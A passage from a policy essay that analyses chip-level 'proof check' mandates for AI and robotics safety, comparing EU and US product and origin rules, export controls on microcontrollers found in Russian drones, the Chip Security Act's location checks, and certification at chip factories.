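| Working check, factory not on the US list | Allowed | Allowed |
| Working check, made by SMIC | Allowed | Banned |
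| No check, factory not on the US list | Banned | Allowed |
| No check, made by SMIC | Banned | Banned |

The table assumes that the thermostat meets every other requirement. The US rule excludes a chip that does its job in the second row and admits one that doesn't in the third. An origin rule would therefore be a poor way to enforce a proof check, because domestic companies also have commercial reasons to leave the check out.

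There is still a sensible argument for rules about origin. Testers can confirm that a chip refuses an unsigned program, but they cannot easily rule out a hidden back door, such as the slowly charging capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. A government that believes a hostile state could order a manufacturer to add one may prefer to refuse all of that manufacturer's chips, including harmless ones. If it is also worried about chips that lack the required checks, it would need functional tests as well.

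EU law already takes some account of origin. When authorities judge how serious a security risk is, they must also consider non-technical factors, such as a foreign state's undue influence over a supplier. Member states may restrict suppliers on similar grounds. Authorities can order a product off the market even if it meets all the Act's requirements, when it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety.

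Companies can try to get round either kind of rule. They might meet a functional rule with a check that works only in the official test, so inspectors would have to vary their tests. To avoid an origin rule, a company might move production to a factory that is not on the list. Agencies could then lawfully buy the chips even if the design had not changed.

### Objections about cost

Some complaints about the EU Act come from small software businesses. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ron Elemans, who called the duties due in 2027 "extremely heavy". He objected in particular to having to provide at least five years of free security updates. On this reading of the Act, the five years start again each time someone buys a particular version of an app.

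The Act addresses part of this objection. A software company may provide security fixes for only the latest version if users of earlier versions can upgrade without paying for the new version or for new equipment. Small businesses will pay lower fees for outside assessment, and the smallest may use simplified technical documents. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presented its practical guidance as part of a simplification effort.

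These concessions help hardware makers less. A thermostat company cannot replace a faulty chip with a free download. A small chipmaker must still pay a reduced fee to have its security functions assessed, while a rival without those functions avoids the fee. Demand from manufacturers of finished products is the better answer to that problem, because they need secure chips to meet their own duties and may be willing to pay for them.

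In the United States, the alert *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* warns that suppliers may have to redesign products to replace banned chips. Congress gave them five years to prepare, and they can still sell existing designs to private customers. Compatible chips could also reduce the cost of redesign. If a GD32 turned out to come from a banned factory, a supplier might be able to fit ST's chip to the same board and keep the same firmware, paying more for the part but little for engineering. A product built around a chip with no compatible substitute would be much more expensive to change.

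### Analysis: adapting the EU rules to a proof check

The Cyber Resilience Act would be a good starting point for a proof-check mandate because it holds one company responsible for the finished product and everything inside it. Its risk assessment would need to change because it lets a thermostat company, for example, decide that secure start-up is unnecessary and explain why. A mandate would have to name the machines that need a proof check, such as robot arms above a certain force, and not let their manufacturers opt out.

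Whether outside assessment is required should also depend on the machine. If it depended only on the chip, a manufacturer could avoid assessment by choosing a chip with no proof check. The European Commission can already add new product categories to classes I and II, normally with at least 12 months' notice. It could use this power to require outside assessment of robot controllers, but adding a proof check to the essential requirements would take new legislation.

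An EU country would have difficulty acting alone, because member states may not add their own cybersecurity requirements for products that comply with the Act and go on general sale. A government might argue that a proof check is a safety measure and so falls under other EU laws. For robot arms, the main one is the Machinery Regulation, which already requires control systems to be reliable and protected against corruption. The argument could fail if a court saw the signature check as a cybersecurity measure.

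The Act lets member states set stricter requirements for products they buy or use for specific purposes, if the requirements are necessary and proportionate. A government could start by buying only robot arms whose controllers had rejected unproven programs in an independent test. Like Section 5949, this rule would use public purchasing to influence manufacturers, but it would allow a GD32 with a working check and exclude an ST chip without one. Private buyers could still buy arms without the check until a wider law applied to them.

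## Export limits: microcontrollers in Russian drones and AI chips in China

Unlike Section 5949, which limits what US agencies may buy, export controls limit what companies may sell abroad. Governments use them to keep useful chips from hostile armies. A buyer who cannot order a restricted chip can smuggle it or use a substitute from a country with different rules.

A proof-check mandate would have the same geographical limit. If the United States and the EU required the check, ST would have to build it into the chips it sold there for the covered machines, but a company in China could still sell chips without it to buyers in other countries. Russian drones provide evidence of what happens with cheap microcontrollers, and Huawei's AI chips do so for a much more complex product.

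### The microcontrollers in the Geran-3

Russia attacks Ukraine with Geran drones, which are based on Iran's Shahed and explode when they reach their target. Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, takes apart crashed drones and publishes lists of their components, partly to learn how the parts reached Russia.

In September 2025, HUR reported that investigators had identified 45 foreign components in the Geran-3, a jet-powered drone with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres. About half were American, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Use UK, Chinese, and German Components*. Eight came from Chinese companies, seven were Swiss, three German, two British and one Japanese. The Swiss parts probably include ST's chips, since the company is based in Geneva.

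The drone contained both the original STM32F103 microcontroller and the compatible GD32F103, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*. It also contained other ST microcontrollers and some from the American company Texas Instruments.

The German site was surprised that the drone contained some Western parts with close Chinese equivalents, because Chinese chips are available to Russia without export restrictions and are presumably cheaper. The site inferred that Russian manufacturers could easily buy the Western chips and were not worried about losing their supply.

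That is plausible, but the drone's designers may not have chosen every chip. They buy some units ready-made, and each unit's supplier chooses the microcontroller, so the ST and GigaDevice chips could have arrived in different units. Price would also have been a weak reason to switch, because a GigaDevice microcontroller costs about half a dollar on average, while the jet engine alone reportedly costs more than $10,000.

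### How ST's chips kept reaching Russia

Ukrainian investigators were still finding STM32 chips in 2026. *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones* (Tang, 2026) reports that the components of the newer Geran-4, which HUR published in May, included an STM32. One STM32 found in 2026 dated from July 2025, more than three years after Western governments imposed strict export controls on Russia.

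By May 2026, a Ukrainian military database had 270 entries for ST parts in Russian drones, cruise missiles and electronic warfare systems, more than half of them for STM32 microcontrollers. These microcontrollers usually run the flight controller, which processes navigation data and manages the engine, but investigators have also found them in the units that control warheads.

ST makes hundreds of millions of STM32 chips a year for ordinary products. Tang, who writes for the sanctions research company Kharon, found no evidence that ST had broken any export rules. She used company filings and trade records to trace one route by which the chips could reach Russia:

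1. The Hong Kong subsidiary of Avnet, an American distributor, sells ST microcontrollers to the Chinese company Hobbywing.
2. Hobbywing builds microcontrollers into electronic speed controllers, the circuits that regulate a drone's motors.
3. Sanrui, a Chinese maker of drone propulsion systems, buys speed controllers from Hobbywing. It bought more than $7 million worth in the first half of 2025.
4. A Sanrui subsidiary, Jiangxi Xintuo, exported drone products to Russian buyers in 2023 and 2024.

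Hobbywing's purchases from the Avnet subsidiary rose from RMB 2.76 million in 2024 to RMB 13.15 million in 2025, mainly because it bought more ST microcontrollers. At least three speed controllers sold under Sanrui's T-Motor brand contain an STM32. Tang acknowledges that none of this shows that a chip from a Russian weapon took this route. The exports to Russia in the trade records also predate the jump in Hobbywing's purchases.

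Even so, a seller's checks on its own customers may not be enough, because the product that crosses the Russian border is a speed controller or a complete motor system, and its paperwork need not mention ST. Sanctions on one company in the chain may also have only a temporary effect. After the United States restricted exports to Xintuo in 2024, Sanrui's 2025 filings listed two trading firms as significant customers, although they had barely appeared in earlier filings. Both were exporting to drone manufacturers in "Eastern Europe", and companies in one firm's network had shipped motors and electronics to Russia.

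Unchecked microcontrollers could follow the same path. Investigators would struggle to trace written promises, like those the FCC planned for demodulators, through several companies and at least two countries.

### What the drones show about substitution

The drone evidence shows that Russia used a compatible chip, the GD32, but also kept obtaining the original STM32. It does not show how far the GD32 has replaced the STM32, because HUR's reports identify the kinds of component in particular drones but not how many of each Russia uses. The recovered drones may also not be typical.

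Replacement seems to have gone further in some components than in others. In one drone antenna from 2025, Chinese chips had mostly replaced American ones. Industry experts told Tang that changing the chip in a flight controller often means rewriting software and redesigning the system. This applies to most functional substitutes, but much less to the GD32F103.

A proof check would give drone makers a stronger reason to switch to substitute chips. A smuggled STM32 works as well as one bought legally, so Russia has not needed to replace every STM32. An STM32 with a working proof check would refuse to run an unapproved flight program wherever it ended up, so smuggling new ones would be pointless. A drone maker would instead look for a GD32 without the check or an STM32 made before the mandate. Attackers may therefore turn to substitutes faster than the drones recovered so far suggest.

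Russian drone makers would not need many microcontrollers. Russia was making about 30,000 one-way attack drones a year in 2025 and preparing to double its output, according to UNITED24 Media. If each drone used ten microcontrollers, 30,000 drones would need 300,000, less than 0.1% of the more than 500 million that GigaDevice sold in 2025. Neither the company nor a government could easily notice if so few were diverted.

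### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI accelerators to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to make such diversion easier to detect.

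Its sponsors often describe it as a location-tracking law, but the text is more flexible. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House bill, set out a later version in June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips and computers that companies export for use in data centres. The mechanism could be any of these:

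- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another reliable one, that it still controls all its chips
- a remote check of the chip's location
- another method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are written assurances and not the cryptographic kind that a chip produces.

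In the remote check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

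A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make a signal travel faster. To make the chip seem closer, the smuggler would have to leave another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. Attestation would prevent this if nobody could extract the chip's key.

Huizenga's text would not let the department use the Act to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables the chip outside a permitted area, or anything else that might hinder its operation. The department also could not require physical changes to the hardware for location checks. A diverted chip would keep running, and the department would at most receive a report that something was wrong. A proof check stops a chip from running certain programs, so this version would not let the department require one.

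The Act would not cover microcontrollers, so makers of STM32-based drones would have no new duties under it. It would apply to accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, but not to ordinary central processors or chips that mainly route network traffic.

### The Act's progress through Congress

Senators introduced their version of the Chip Security Act, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025 (LegiPlex, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House version, H.R. 3447, followed a week later with sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Huizenga also drafted an amendment to attach the Act to the annual defence bill for 2026 (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*).

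The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Huizenga then tried to attach the Act to the 2027 defence bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments on its list. The amendment Huizenga offered on the floor concerned transfers of missile technology to Australia and the United Kingdom, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House-passed bill therefore probably does not contain the Act.

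The Act could also pass as part of the Senate's defence bill. A news item from 15 July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that a package of changes to that bill would include the Act. Senate Democrats had voted the day before against starting debate on the bill. In mid-November, senators were still considering whether to include the Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

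The text that the committee approved has weaker requirements than the original bill, according to a comparison in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Huizenga's June amendment loosened them again.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to require a basic mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Required | Required | Optional |
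| First review of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Department must require them | Department may require them | Department may require them |

Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. She also notes that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, and a customer who knows the date could hide evidence of smuggling. The Act's text supports both criticisms. The second applies equally to proof checks, because a factory could fit compliant controllers before an inspector's visit and remove them afterwards.

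### Arguments over location checks

Supporters argue that the Act would keep American chips from China's armed forces. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence about where they end up. Supporters also make a commercial argument. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) states that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to friendly countries. A legitimate data centre in Malaysia, for example, might get its chips sooner if the US government could check that they stayed there.

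The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's report on an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account. The account is weak evidence about cost, but it makes the claim of technical infeasibility less persuasive.

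Security is a more serious objection. Software that responds to queries from an outside server gives attackers another target, and a record of where every advanced chip is would be valuable to a spy. Huizenga's text requires officials who consider stronger mechanisms to study whether these would slow the chips or create new vulnerabilities. The risk would depend largely on the design, since a chip that only signs a random number exposes less than one that reports on its owner's activities.

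Opponents also warn that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips to avoid the Act's requirements. To address this risk, the Act would have the Commerce Department assess the competitiveness of foreign accelerators every year and would allow it to waive the requirements. To grant a waiver, the department would have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act's reach.

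The waiver exists even though the Act's definition of a covered product includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". A definition that broad can cover an American competitor's chip, but it does not give US officials power over a chip that Huawei designs, makes and sells in China. A proof-check mandate with an equally broad definition would have the same gap. The waiver would be a poor model for the mandate, because it would make the arrival of unchecked foreign chips a reason to stop checking domestic ones.

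### Huawei's chips as substitutes

Huawei's Ascend accelerators do the same job as Nvidia's GPUs but do not fit the same boards. A data centre that switches to Ascend needs Huawei's boards and servers, and its engineers must adapt software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's own. The Creality factory had to make almost none of these changes when it switched from ST to GigaDevice microcontrollers.

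These costs fall mainly on the first large user. If adapting an AI company's software costs $20 million, that is $20,000 per chip for a company with 1,000 accelerators but $200 per chip for one with 100,000. Later companies pay much less if the first publishes its work.

This has begun to happen. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, is less demanding than training a new model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek's experience shows that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for a commercial service, but not that they work as well for every task.

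Supply is a bigger obstacle than software. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones do less computing per unit of energy.

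The warning that buyers will switch to Chinese chips is therefore weak in the short term. To avoid a location check that need not change the hardware, a large customer outside China would have to rewrite software and compete with Chinese companies for scarce Ascend chips. A customer planning to pass Nvidia chips on to China would have a much stronger motive to avoid the check, but the purpose of the Act is to stop that customer. DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips doesn't support the warning either, because DeepSeek is in China, where US export controls already restrict purchases of Nvidia's best chips. A location check on exports to other countries would have made little difference to it.

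The warning deserves more weight over a longer period. Restrictions give Chinese developers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which makes the chips more useful to everyone. If Huawei later has chips to spare, much of that work will already be done for foreign buyers.

A proof check would also burden customers much more than a location check. It would block any model without a valid proof, and proofs for large AI models might be expensive or impossible to produce. A company that could not get its model approved might accept a slower, less efficient chip that ran it anyway. The limited supply of substitutes would still matter, but the gap in total capacity between the United States and China would not show whether the mandate was working. Export controls can succeed by keeping a rival behind, whereas a safety mandate could fail if a single data centre, perhaps with only 7%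 of the largest one's capacity, ran one dangerous model.

### Why a few wafers can supply an army

Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. The CKS32F103, one of the replacements for ST's microcontroller, measures 2.7 by 2.6 millimetres, so about 4,000 fit on a 200-millimetre wafer, a common size in older factories. The 300,000 microcontrollers in the drone example would need only about 75 wafers, or fewer than 100 if one chip in five was defective.

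A microcontroller also doesn't need recent technology. Factories in many countries can still make chips like the STM32F103, which dates from 2007. If one factory refused an order from GigaDevice because the design had no proof check, GigaDevice could probably take the order to another.

Unlike microcontrollers, large AI accelerators use pieces of silicon that can each cover about 800 square millimetres, so even a 300-millimetre wafer holds only about 60. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need almost 1,700 wafers if each accelerator used one such piece and none were defective. Those wafers must come from one of the few factories that can print the smallest circuits. Nvidia relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Accelerators also need fast memory, which only a few companies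 make.

A government trying to control accelerators can therefore watch a few suppliers for orders too large to hide, whereas for microcontrollers it would have to watch a great many factories for purchases indistinguishable from other customers' orders.

### Factory control as a safety measure

Tegmark and Omohundro expected chip plants to refuse to sell GPUs without safety checks. But a plant receives orders as files that describe the shapes on each layer of the chip, and working out from these whether a circuit really checks proofs would be a major research project. An outside body would have to examine the design first.

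Suppose a new company wants to sell an accelerator. The certification body tests the design and attacks its proof check. It then signs a certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the layout files, a short number that changes if anyone alters the files. When the company places its order, the factory recalculates the fingerprint and begins production only if it matches the one on the certificate. The factory also reports how many wafers it makes, so inspectors can compare production with sales.

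If no factory would make chips without the proof check, a lawful competitor could not leave it out to save money or to attract customers who wanted to run unapproved models. Export officials would also not have to track every chip through distributors in other countries, because the unchecked version would not exist. Participating foreign factories would apply the same rule to their own customers.

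The fingerprint covers only what the factory makes. If part of the proof check is in firmware that the company can replace later, the certificate is little evidence of how the chip will behave after an update. The essential parts, including the public key and the circuit that blocks any program without a valid signature, would need to be in the silicon. A company might also describe its accelerator as a chip for games or scientific computing, so the rule would have to apply to any chip above a certain computing capacity.

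Congress is not moving in this direction. Huizenga's text exempts companies that only manufacture a chip and did not design it from the Act's requirements. That is reasonable for location software, which the designer can add after manufacture, but it also exempts the companies best placed to stop an unchecked design. The MATCH Act could also become part of the Senate's defence bill. It would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. It would limit how many accelerators Chinese factories could make but would not require a proof check in any of them.

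Factory control would work only if other governments agreed to it. Taiwan would have to require TSMC to follow the rule, and the Netherlands would have to make compliance a condition of buying ASML's machines. Chinese factories already make Huawei's accelerators, so control would be incomplete from the start. Accelerators made before the rule would also remain in use, though they wear out and soon become inefficient compared with new ones.

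### How long the concentration may last

A country that fears losing access to advanced chips has a strong reason to build its own factories. The US House Select Committee on China has published a report on how China uses legal and illegal means to do this, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The committee recommends the MATCH Act in response. Tighter limits on equipment would probably slow Chinese factories, but they would also make a domestic supply of equipment more valuable to China.

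Epoch estimates that the capacity of China's largest sites is 7% of that of the world's largest. If that share doubled every year (to 14%, 28%, 56% and then 112%), China would catch up in about four years. If it doubled every two years, catching up would take about eight. The largest sites elsewhere are growing too, so even the slower case requires China to grow faster than its competitors for all eight years.

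A safety mandate could fail well before then, once a company outside the system could supply enough unchecked accelerators for one dangerous model. The number needed may fall as developers learn to get the same results with less computing. Factory control should therefore be seen as a way to gain some years, though nobody can say with confidence how many.

Those years would be most useful for reaching an agreement with China. Export controls give one side an advantage, so the other side has a strong reason to evade them. A proof check that applied equally to chips from TSMC and from Chinese factories would protect both countries from the same accidents and attacks. Chinese officials might accept it if their own experts could examine the certified designs. They would be less likely to agree if the certificates were also used to decide which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips.

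Even an agreement between the largest microcontroller producers would leave out too many factories and old chips. A government that wanted proof checks in drones would do better to inspect the drones sold in its own market. Inspections would not stop an enemy state from building its own drones with whichever microcontrollers it can get, as Russia does.
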